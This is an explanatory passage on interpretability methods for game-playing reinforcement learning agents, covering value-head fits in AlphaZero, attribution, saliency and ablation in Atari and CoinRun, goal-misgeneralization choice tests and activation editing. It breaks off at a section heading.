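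The same indifference complicates the tests for the two remaining concepts, dead and captured cells. A *dead* cell is an empty cell that can't affect the result whichever player fills it, and a *captured* cell is one that already effectively belongs to one player. The agent passed if it left these cells empty for the rest of the game, and at the end of training it still failed about 25% of the tests. The probes also detected these concepts less well than the others, so the network may not fully recognise such cells. But an agent that recognised them perfectly might still fill one in a game it had already won, because wasting a move wouldn't change the result. Counting only moves made while the result was still in doubt would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

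An agent that relies on bridges to win and neglects them when it can win without them is probably using them as a means. Testing whether it also values bridges for their own sake would require positions in which forming one loses the game.

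## Reading value and advantage outputs directly

A higher value output means that the network predicts a better outcome for the agent, whereas a concept probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network evaluates the concept as good or bad. Researchers have therefore measured how the value output changes with the pieces on a chessboard or the objects on a screen. Some agents also have an advantage output, which shows how much the next action matters.

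### The weight of a queen

McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the output of AlphaZero's value head:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ lists the values of some concepts in a position, $\mathbf{w}$ gives each concept a weight, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and AlphaZero's value head ends with the same function. In the simplest version, the five concepts are the player's number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, each minus the opponent's number.

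If a queen has a weight of 0.9 and $b$ is 0, a player who is a queen ahead has a predicted value of $\tanh(0.9)$, or about 0.72. A second extra queen adds only about 0.23, raising the value to 0.95. A forecast should behave like this, because a player who is already winning has little left to gain.

The fit looks for the weights that minimise the average absolute error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat{v}_n - v_n\right|$$

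In this expression, $v_n$ is AlphaZero's value for position $n$. McGrath and colleagues used the same number of positions as for their probes, but for the piece weights they kept only positions where the two sides differed in at least one piece count. They first tried minimizing squared errors, as in their probes, but this systematically underestimated the weights. Positions in the middle of a queen exchange may partly explain this, because the piece count there can be far from AlphaZero's value. Squaring gives such large errors extra influence, and the fit can reduce them by lowering the queen's weight.

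McGrath and colleagues repeated the fit on versions of the network saved throughout training. After 128,000 steps, the fitted weights were close to the conventional piece values, which were not part of AlphaZero's training.

They then fitted the same formula to six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Material began to predict AlphaZero's value at about 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became useful from 32,000 steps. Space came late and had a low weight. Imbalance had a small negative weight and made almost no difference. Kramnik's reading of the games fits this order. He thought the 64,000-step version differed from the 32,000-step version mainly in its understanding of king safety, and that the earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices.

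These weights show whether a concept goes with a higher or lower evaluation, but they describe the formula rather than the network's calculation. An extra queen also gives a player more possible moves, so when the formula includes only piece counts, the queen's weight includes part of the value of mobility. Adding mobility as a separate concept would probably lower the queen's weight without changing anything in AlphaZero. Similarly, imbalance may have a small weight because the material term already covers most of what it measures.

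The weights also depend on how the concepts are scaled. McGrath and colleagues divided each of Stockfish's concepts by its standard deviation so that they could compare the weights. A concept that hardly varies between positions will therefore have a low weight, even if it is decisive on the rare occasions when it changes.

### Piece values under other rules

If queens matter to AlphaZero only because they help it win, the weight it gives them should depend on the rules. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess, most of which change a single rule. In Torpedo chess, for example, a pawn can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, not only from its starting square.

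For each variant, they estimated piece values from 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at about one second per move. They used the same kind of formula as McGrath and colleagues, but fitted it to the results of the games instead of the value head's output. They then divided every weight by the pawn's, so a pawn is always worth 1.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
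| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can also move backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values for ordinary chess are close to those in chess books, which put the queen between 8.5 and 10 pawns. When pawns can move sideways, the queen is worth only 5.92 pawns. All four pieces lose between 38% and 47% of their value in pawns, as one would expect if the pawn had become much stronger, so the queen itself has not necessarily become weaker. Tomašev and colleagues also attribute the change to the pawns' greater mobility. AlphaZero often exchanged a knight or a bishop for two pawns in this variant, which is consistent with the estimates.

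Tomašev and colleagues present these numbers as approximations, because AlphaZero's games don't cover the full range of human play. The numbers also measure how strongly each piece was associated with winning, and only indirectly how AlphaZero evaluates it. The two should be close, though, because training pushes the value head towards the expected result.

The shift suggests that AlphaZero values pieces instrumentally, as means to winning. Its training never rewarded it for holding pieces under any of these rules, and the value it gave them changed with their usefulness. Shannon's chess program would still count a queen as 9 under the Torpedo rules unless someone changed the number.

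However, Tomašev and colleagues compared separate networks, each trained under its own rules, so the table shows how training affects piece values rather than how a trained network would respond to a new rule. A network trained on ordinary chess would probably still rate a queen at about nine pawns if it played Torpedo without further training. That rating could come from an outdated forecast or from valuing queens for their own sake, and we couldn't tell which from the rating alone.

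AlphaZero's play in Self-capture chess is more direct evidence. In this variant, players can capture their own pieces, usually to open a line for an attack or an escape route for the king. AlphaZero did so in 52.5% of its games. Most of these captures were of pawns, but in about 1% of them it captured its own queen. According to Tomašev and colleagues, most of the queen captures were unnecessary and came in positions AlphaZero was already winning.

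As in Hex, moves that all keep a safe win have almost the same value, so even a mild preference for keeping queens might have decided the choice. A very weak preference could still have gone unnoticed, because small search errors can also decide between moves with nearly equal values. AlphaZero was similarly indifferent to checkmate in the variant where stalemate counts as a win. Stalemate ended 37.2% of the decisive games, partly because AlphaZero often chose it when it could have given checkmate.

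### Tracing a value to objects on the screen

Fitting weights to concepts requires defining the concepts first. This is easy for chess pieces but harder for a video game, where the network's input is an image. *Attribution* starts from the network instead, dividing an output among the parts of the input or the activations of a hidden layer.

If the output were a weighted sum, each part's share would be its weight times its activation, but networks aren't that simple. Suppose a network's value is the sum of two activations, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Their sum is 2, so a small change in either doesn't affect the value, and a method based only on small changes would give both a share of zero.

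A method called *integrated gradients* avoids this problem. It raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up their effects along the way. In the example, both activations raise the value equally until it reaches 1, halfway along the path, and neither has any effect after that. Each therefore has a share of 0.5. In general, if $F$ calculates the value from a layer's activations $\mathbf{a}$, the shares are:

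$$\mathbf{a} \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha\mathbf{a})\,d\alpha$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ measures the effect of a small change in each activation, and $\odot$ multiplies each activation by the result for that activation. The shares add up to the difference between the network's value and the value it would give if every activation in the layer were zero.

Researchers have applied this method to an agent that plays CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps from left to right through a randomly generated level, avoiding enemies, saws and lava, to collect a coin at the end, which is the only source of reward. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, the agent's value output estimates the probability of finishing the level, reduced for the time it will take. A value of 0.90 can therefore mean near-certain success about 100 steps from now, or a 90% chance of success almost immediately.

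The value output and the policy share all but the last layer of the network. The researchers attributed the value to activations in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which process the image, and combined those activations into a small number of features. They looked at the images where each feature was most active to see what it detected, and found detectors for coins, saws and enemies moving left. Coins usually contributed positively to the value, and enemies negatively.

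The method also explained some mistakes. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall and the network misidentified it as a coin. At another, the value fell from 94% to 85% when the network misidentified the crouching agent as a saw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

The sign of a share can be misleading. Every level ends with a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Both calculations give the same value on every ordinary level, but the wall's share is positive in the first and negative in the second. For the same reason, a positive share for the coin doesn't show whether the agent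 treats the coin as good or only as a sign that the level is nearly over.

The researchers also trained an agent on only 100 levels. It finished almost all of them, but fewer than two thirds of the levels it had never seen. Its value output rose smoothly during a level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps were left, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. A background object could contribute positively to this agent's value output because it showed how far the agent had come, which would not mean that the agent found the object desirable.

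### Value and advantage in a driving game

The value output covers everything that affects the agent's prospects, including things it can do nothing about. An advantage compares actions in the same state, so whatever affects them all equally cancels out. Some agents estimate the two separately. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a network that splits into two branches after its first layers. One branch produces a number for the state and the other a number for each action, and the network combines them into action values:

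$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \left(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'}A(s,a')\right)$$

The last term is the average of the advantage branch's outputs over all $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions. If it were not subtracted, the network could add 10 to $V$ and subtract 10 from every $A$ without changing any action value, so training on $Q$ would not determine $V$ or $A$.

Using the average also changes what the outputs mean. At the fork in the maze, where $Q$ is 0.81 for left and 0 for right, the value branch would produce the average, 0.405, and the advantage of turning left would also be 0.405. For a mouse that always turns left, the true value is 0.81 and the true advantage of turning left is zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this difference but chose the average because it made training more stable. The order of the actions stays the same, so the agent can act using the advantage branch alone.

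To find out what each branch had learned, they made *saliency maps*, which are heat maps of how strongly each part of an image affects an output. They calculated how much each output would change if a pixel changed slightly, ignoring whether the output rose or fell. For the advantage branch, they used the output for the best action.

Wang and colleagues show the maps for two moments in Enduro, a driving game in which the player overtakes other cars. The value branch depended on the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear, and on the displayed score. The advantage branch depended on very little in the image when no cars were just ahead, but when one was immediately in front, it stood out on the advantage map.

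A car on the horizon can affect how well the race will go without making it better to steer left or right now. The value map includes such a car, while the advantage map shows what matters for the current choice. The difference between actions can be tiny compared with the value of the state. Wang and colleagues measured both in the submarine game Seaquest, using an agent without separate value and advantage branches. The average state value was about 15, and the average gap between the best and second-best actions was about 0.04.

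This makes saliency maps hard to interpret when an agent has only action values. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) points out that each output of such an agent reflects both the value of the state and the value of the action. If a car stands out on the map, it may have changed the estimated value of the state, the agent's choice of action, or both. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes separate maps for the policy and the value estimate of actor-critic agents.

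An advantage can also leave out things that the agent values. If a chess player keeps an extra queen whichever of two moves it plays, and the queen helps equally after either move, the queen adds nothing to the advantage of either one. A researcher who looked only at advantages could miss what the player was relying on to win. A saliency map is also ambiguous because it has no sign. The score stood out on the value map for Enduro, but the map doesn't show whether a higher score raised or lowered the value. Even if it raised the value, the network might have used the score only to tell how far the race had progressed.

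### A hidden value estimate in Pong

Many agents choose their actions with a policy network that has no value output. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues investigated whether such a network still estimates value internally. They trained agents to play Pong, a two-player tennis game, and studied one agent whose policy and value estimate came from separate networks.

They first tried to find the estimate without telling the probe what the values were. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the value of a moment for one player should be minus its value for the other. Dumas and colleagues recorded games from both sides and trained a probe $f$ on the activations for each pair of views, $s$ and $s'$, to minimise:

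$$\left(f(s) + f(s')\right)^2 + \alpha\left[\left(1 - |f(s)|\right)^2 + \left(1 - |f(s')|\right)^2\right]$$

The first part is zero when the two numbers are opposites. A probe that always returned 0 would make it zero too, so the second part, weighted by $\alpha$, pushes each number towards 1 or −1.

This method found the value estimate in late layers of the value network, but not in the policy network. In the policy network and in earlier layers, the probe mainly detected which side the ball was on or approaching. The formula favors this result, because a probe that returns 1 when the ball is on one player's side and −1 when it is on the other's has an error of zero. A probe that correctly reported true values of 0.3 and −0.3 would have an error of $0.98\alpha$.

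Dumas and colleagues also trained probes to match the value network's output directly, and with these they did find a value estimate in the policy network. As with the chess probes, the policy network may estimate value, or it may only track the ball and the paddles, from which a probe could work out a good approximation. The agent's own value output was also a poor guide, because it usually predicted an even game until the ball had passed a paddle.

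Dumas and colleagues call their work an initial exploration. They did not measure how closely any of their probes matched the agent's value output or the rewards that followed, so their results are based on looking at recorded games. Their experiments used Pong, and they name Bomberman as another two-player game where the method could work. A reader suggested testing the probes on artificial positions in which the paddle misses the ball by increasing distances. A value estimate should depend on whether the paddle can still reach the ball, even when the ball stays on the same side.

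### Testing the explanations

Saliency maps make it easy to tell a convincing story about an agent. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, 2019) collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used them to interpret agents playing Atari games. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but researchers had tested only three with further experiments. The claim about the two branches in Enduro was among the untested ones.

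Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations of their own by changing the game and making new saliency maps. The best known concerns Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks. The tunnel stood out in the saliency map of Atrey and colleagues' agent, a possible sign that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel stood out less in some places than in others, so the maps didn't support the idea that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

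In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score at one number, reset it repeatedly, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The saliency map correctly indicated that the score mattered to the agent, but it could not show how. The measurements also showed no substantial relation between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although enemies had seemed to stand out more when they were close.

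Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them. The same caution applies to attribution. Its shares have a sign and add up to a known total, but a person still has to decide what a feature detects and why it matters.

*Ablation* offers a way to check, by removing a feature and measuring what changes. The researchers who studied CoinRun edited their agent's network so that the next layer no longer received the part of the activations that belonged to a chosen feature. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the feature's direction, the next layer receives:

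$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{a}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{u}$$

They used this method to make one agent blind to saws and another blind to enemies moving left, then ran each on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
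| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The agent that was blind to saws hit them about 34 times as often as before but avoided enemies equally well. The other agent ran into far more left-moving enemies, and also somewhat more right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can change direction. A mistaken label would be unlikely to produce such specific failures.

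The edited agent was only partly blind to saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible on the screen, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the edited agent did with visible saws. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting saws that the attribution had missed. McGrath and colleagues also warn, in the case of AlphaZero, that editing can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the later layers may then behave incoherently. This is unlikely to explain the CoinRun result, because the agent's other abilities hardly changed.

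The researchers found the saw feature through the value output, but the agent doesn't use that output to choose its actions. Removing the feature changed the agent's behaviour because the policy depends on the same layer. The test therefore shows that the agent uses the feature to avoid saws, but not why it avoids them. An agent that could no longer detect saws would run into more of them whether it had avoided them only to reach the coin or for their own sake.

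## Choice tests in altered environments

Unlike ablation, a *choice test* changes the game instead of the agent's network. The researcher picks two things that appeared together in training, such as the cheese and the top right-hand corner of the maze, separates them, and records which one the agent pursues.

The result means little if the agent no longer plays competently. A mouse that gets stuck against a wall also fails to reach the cheese, but that is no evidence that it was heading for the corner. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) therefore distinguishes capability failures, in which the agent does nothing sensible in the new environment, from *goal misgeneralization*, in which it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

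Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new environment. They provisionally define it as capable if a little extra training would enable it to do the task well. Without this condition, a mouse that had never learned to reach the middle of a maze might seem to prefer the corner.

### A coin in the wrong place

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin in its usual place, next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin on the way.

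Training new agents with the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further. Agents of this design can therefore learn to seek a coin wherever it is, which suggests the original agent didn't lack the necessary skill.

An agent that always runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so a success rate needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Even the agent that had only found coins at the end of a level missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the sight of a coin may have attracted it slightly.

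Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. When they trained agents with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agents learned to collect coins everywhere.

A success rate can mislead without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, up and right, and down and right collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's success rate alone doesn't show that it usually goes for the coin.

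With so many levels, chance can't explain the gap of 3.63 percentage points, but a difference in skill can. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent did better because it avoided monsters and lava, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Making the coin invisible is a better control because it compares the agent with itself, at the same level of skill. Armstrong and colleagues were presenting a proprietary method that raised the rate to 71.70%, so a poor result for the standard agent made their method look better. But they also show the standard agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in plain view behind it.

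None of these controls shows whether the agent recognised the coin. Researchers who traced a CoinRun agent's value output to objects on the screen found a coin detector, but it once mistook a background shape next to a wall for a coin. If such a detector relies partly on the wall, it may miss a coin in the middle of a level. Making the coin invisible would not change the score of an agent that doesn't recognise the coin, or of one that recognises it but ignores it. Testing a probe for the coin on levels where the coin has been moved could help distinguish the two.

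### Corners and colours

In their first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right-hand corner during training. When they later placed it at random, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Larger regions led to better results, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese.

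*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) offers an explanation. It calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the rewarded goal. Suppose the cheese and the corner are apart in only 1% of training levels, and each level's return is between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average return. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well produce such a mouse.

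In a separate version of the corner maze, agents given standard training pursued the proxy (the corner) rather than the cheese unless at least about 10% of training levels separated the two. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues removed location as a clue by rewarding the mouse for reaching a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. They then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the only route to the gem led through the red line. Nothing in training determined whether the colour or the shape mattered, so neither choice is a mistake.

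This test was designed to separate colour from shape, but it leaves other explanations open. For example, screens make yellow from red and green light, so the mouse may have learned to head for anything with green in it. A choice between a yellow object and a green one would test this, unlike the choice between the gem and the red line.

Nor do agents always favour colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, and found that shape usually mattered more. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. They then gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as follows:

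$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, an agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore mostly consistent, even between objects they had never seen in training.

Most of these agents had trained on one object and then on another. After the second stage, they still favoured features of the first object, even features the second object lacked. An agent's choice can therefore reflect something its most recent training never rewarded. Consistent choices also don't prove preference, because an agent would consistently choose crosses if its network simply detected crosses better than rings.

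### Keys that open nothing

In the Keys and Chests game that Langosco and colleagues used, an agent moves through a maze and picks up every key it touches. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent is rewarded for each chest it opens but not for keys. A key is therefore a means to opening chests, much as an extra queen is a means to winning in chess, whereas the corner only happened to be where the cheese was.

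Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. With ten keys and five chests, for example, it could use only five keys. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

The extra keys earned nothing, and fetching them delayed the reward for the last chest. At the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a 100-step detour reduces the value of that chest by about 10%. They describe the agent as trying to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They report that its average reward was much lower than in training, but they don't report how often it collected extra keys.

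This is the clearest case of an agent pursuing an instrumental good that is no longer useful. An agent that valued keys only for opening chests, and understood how many it needed, would have stopped at five. This agent's choices seem to be steered towards keys even when keys no longer lead to reward, which would make keys "good" in the third sense.

However, the agent may only have learned a habit. In the training mazes, with five keys and ten chests, every key could open a chest, so picking up every key was always worthwhile and the agent had no need to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. An agent that had learned "go to any key you see" would have done well in training and would collect surplus keys in the test, even if it did not value having them.

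The agent's attempts to reach keys it had already collected support the habit explanation. The game shows these keys in the top right-hand corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them instead of opening the remaining chests. An agent that valued holding keys would gain nothing by reaching them, so the behaviour looks more like an attraction to anything that resembles a key. But an agent that did value keys might also have done this if its network misclassified the display as more keys in the maze.

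A third possibility is that the agent values keys only for opening chests but overestimates their usefulness. In training, an extra key nearly always let it open another chest. If its network still predicts this, the agent will collect more keys than it needs. A chess network might similarly overrate the queen if the rules changed and it received no further training.

A researcher could measure how strongly keys attract the agent by setting a time limit that makes it leave a chest unopened for each surplus key it fetches, then counting the chests it gives up. The researcher could not tell from this count what causes the attraction, since a strong habit and a strong preference could lead to the same number.

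Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same tendency in their version of the game, which had 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. The tendency persisted until levels with more keys than chests made up about 10% of training. This doesn't show whether the agents had a habit or a preference, because more varied training should weaken either one.

Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. Shields earn no reward. The agent trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, and was then tested for 200 steps.

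Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters after the first 25 steps, which made further shields useless. The agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields anyway and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced levels without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random would by accident. The agent trained on short episodes may have valued shields, or it may have kept a habit that had nearly always been right while monsters were around.

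### Agents and devices

So far, the claim that an agent is pursuing something has depended largely on people watching it play. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a way to calculate how likely it is. They describe a *device* by a rule that links its inputs to its actions, and an *agent* by a goal. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well: it turns on the heating below a certain temperature, or it tries to keep the room close to that temperature. For other systems, one description predicts the behaviour much better. If both are equally likely at the start, the probability that a system with path $\tau$ is an agent is:

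$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the path's probability averaged over a set of possible goals, allowing for mistakes, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability averaged over a set of possible rules.

Suppose a mouse can move in four directions and has four possible goals. It takes ten steps, and each is the single best move towards the same goal. If all mistake rates are equally likely in advance, an agent with that goal would take this path with probability 1/11. Since there are four possible goals, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is about 0.023.

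In the experiments by Orseau and colleagues, a device's rule can depend only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. If the mouse takes all ten steps straight ahead through empty cells, $p_{\text{dev}}$ is about 0.0035, and the probability that the mouse is an agent is 87%. If it turns halfway although the way ahead is clear, it has acted differently in the same situation, which a simple rule predicts poorly. $p_{\text{dev}}$ then falls to about 0.00006, and the probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 99.8%.

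Langosco and colleagues included this test in their definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires that the reward be low and that the goal description explain the agent's path better than the device description. They checked the definition on four kinds of path in a 20×20 grid. In the table, a lower number means the description makes the path more probable.

| Path | Goal description, $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | Device description, $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
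|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal in its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly distinguishes the mouse that heads for the wrong place from the one that is lost. But Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with simple scripts that imitated behaviour they had seen, so the results in the table don't come directly from the trained agents. They acknowledge that in large environments, choosing a sensible set of goals is hard and the calculation soon becomes impractical.

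A high probability of being an agent doesn't mean that the network contains a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well by reacting only to the current position, without looking ahead. Saying that it wants to win is still much simpler than listing its weights. Similarly, a mouse with a habit of approaching keys would follow much the same paths as one with the goal of having keys. The test would probably classify both mice as agents, because the devices in these experiments react only to the cell in front of them and can't represent a habit of approaching distant keys.

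### Preference or ability

Two agents may also choose differently because one of them is less skilled. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a method for separating differences of preference from differences of ability. They find a state $s$ where agents A and B choose different actions, and let each continue from there for ten steps. If A ends in state $o_A$ and B in $o_B$, the disagreement counts as one of preference when it meets three conditions:

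1. The agents are confident in their choices, with an average confidence above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. They value the starting state about equally: $|V_A(s) - V_B(s)| < 0.1$.
3. They value their own outcomes about equally: $|V_A(o_A) - V_B(o_B)| < 0.1$.

If both agents' value estimates were similar at the start but one agent's own estimate was much lower at the end, the method attributes the disagreement to a difference in ability.

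Gajcin and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a car has to merge into a lane next to another vehicle. A cautious agent slowed down and merged behind the other vehicle. They compared this agent with others that received more reward for making progress.

| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious agent | Counted as differences of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
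| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The agent with a weight of 1 still merged behind the other vehicle, while agents with higher weights sped up and merged in front. The result of zero for a weight of 1 is therefore reasonable. Gajcin and colleagues also compared pairs of agents that had the same training, and compared trained agents to ones that had barely learned the task. Each comparison produced at least 1,800 disagreements, and the method counted none of them as differences in preference.

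The results depend on the chosen thresholds, as Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge, and on each agent's estimate of its own success. Suppose a researcher compares the key-collecting agent with one that leaves surplus keys alone. If the key collector wrongly expects every key to open a chest, it may value its own outcome as highly as the other agent values its own, and the method would count the mistake as a preference. The researcher could compare actual rewards instead, but then an agent that really did prefer keys would receive less reward and appear less able.

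### Why board games are harder to test

In a maze, a researcher can move the cheese and leave the corner where it is. In chess, the rules make the queen useful for winning, so the researcher has to look for positions that can be won only by giving up the queen. An agent may keep its queen in such a position simply because the winning move is hard to find.

Self-play also makes a strong attachment to queens unlikely. In the mazes, agents kept pursuing a proxy when training rarely separated it from the reward. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, probably including many positions where keeping the queen loses the game. Training would tend to remove an attachment that made it lose games, but a weak attachment, or one that matters only in rare positions, could survive.

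The agents-and-devices test is also impractical for chess. It requires the best moves for every possible goal, which a computer can calculate in a small grid but not in chess.

A researcher could use sacrifices to measure how much of its chance of winning an agent would give up to keep its queen. Suppose its chance of winning is 0.60 if it keeps the queen and 0.70 if it sacrifices it. An agent that valued keeping the queen as much as a 0.05 increase in its chance of winning would make the sacrifice, while one that valued it at 0.15 would not. The researcher could test many sacrifices with different gains to look for the point where the agent starts to give up its queen. As a control, the researcher could test moves that gain as much without losing a queen and are equally hard to find.

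An agent with no attachment to its queen would also refuse the sacrifice if it wrongly estimated its chance of winning afterwards at 0.55. The researcher could account for such errors by using the agent's own forecasts, but these would already explain most of AlphaZero's choices, because its search chooses mainly by them. Any attachment might instead make its forecasts too high for positions where it keeps the queen, and the researcher could not distinguish this from an ordinary error.

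A researcher could break the connection between having a queen and winning by changing the rules of chess, for example so that a player who still has a queen after move 40 loses. AlphaZero's search would apply this rule whenever it looked that far ahead, but at move 20 it would rely mostly on the network's outdated forecasts from ordinary chess. The researcher could retrain the network until its forecasts were accurate under the new rule, but this training would also reward giving up the queen and might remove the attachment to queens that the test was meant to find.

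Most of AlphaZero's captures of its own queen in Self-capture chess came in positions it was already winning, so they avoid some of these problems. To tell whether it made these captures less often than an indifferent player would, the researcher has to account for how often it had the chance. As in CoinRun, this requires a baseline, which here is how often AlphaZero would have captured its queen if it had chosen at random among the moves that kept the win.

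## Editing internal representations and observing the choice

A choice test can show that an agent collects surplus keys, but not whether it does so from habit or preference. Some researchers therefore leave the game unchanged and edit the network's activations while the agent chooses a move.

Editing an agent's activations can show that they affect its choices, which a probe can't show. A probe might detect the cheese's position in a maze agent's activations even if the agent never used it. But if a researcher changes only those activations and the mouse turns towards a different square, the later layers must be responding to them.

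### Patching, ablation and steering

*Activation patching* replaces some of a network's activations with those it produced for a different input. Suppose a network controls a mouse that turns toward whichever side of a maze has the cheese. A researcher can run the network once with the cheese on the left and once with it on the right, then copy some of the second run's activations into the first. If the mouse now turns right, the copied activations carried the information that changed the mouse's choice.

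Ablation, the method that made a CoinRun agent blind to saws, removes part of a network's activity, usually by setting it to zero.

*Activation steering* adds a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the change. The vector can come from a probe's weights, or from subtracting the activations for one input from those for another. If $\mathbf{v}$ is what a feature currently contributes, steering with $\alpha = -1$ ablates that feature.

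Ablation shows whether an agent's usual choice depends on a component. Patching and steering can also show whether changing the component is enough to produce a different choice.

### The maze agent's cheese channels

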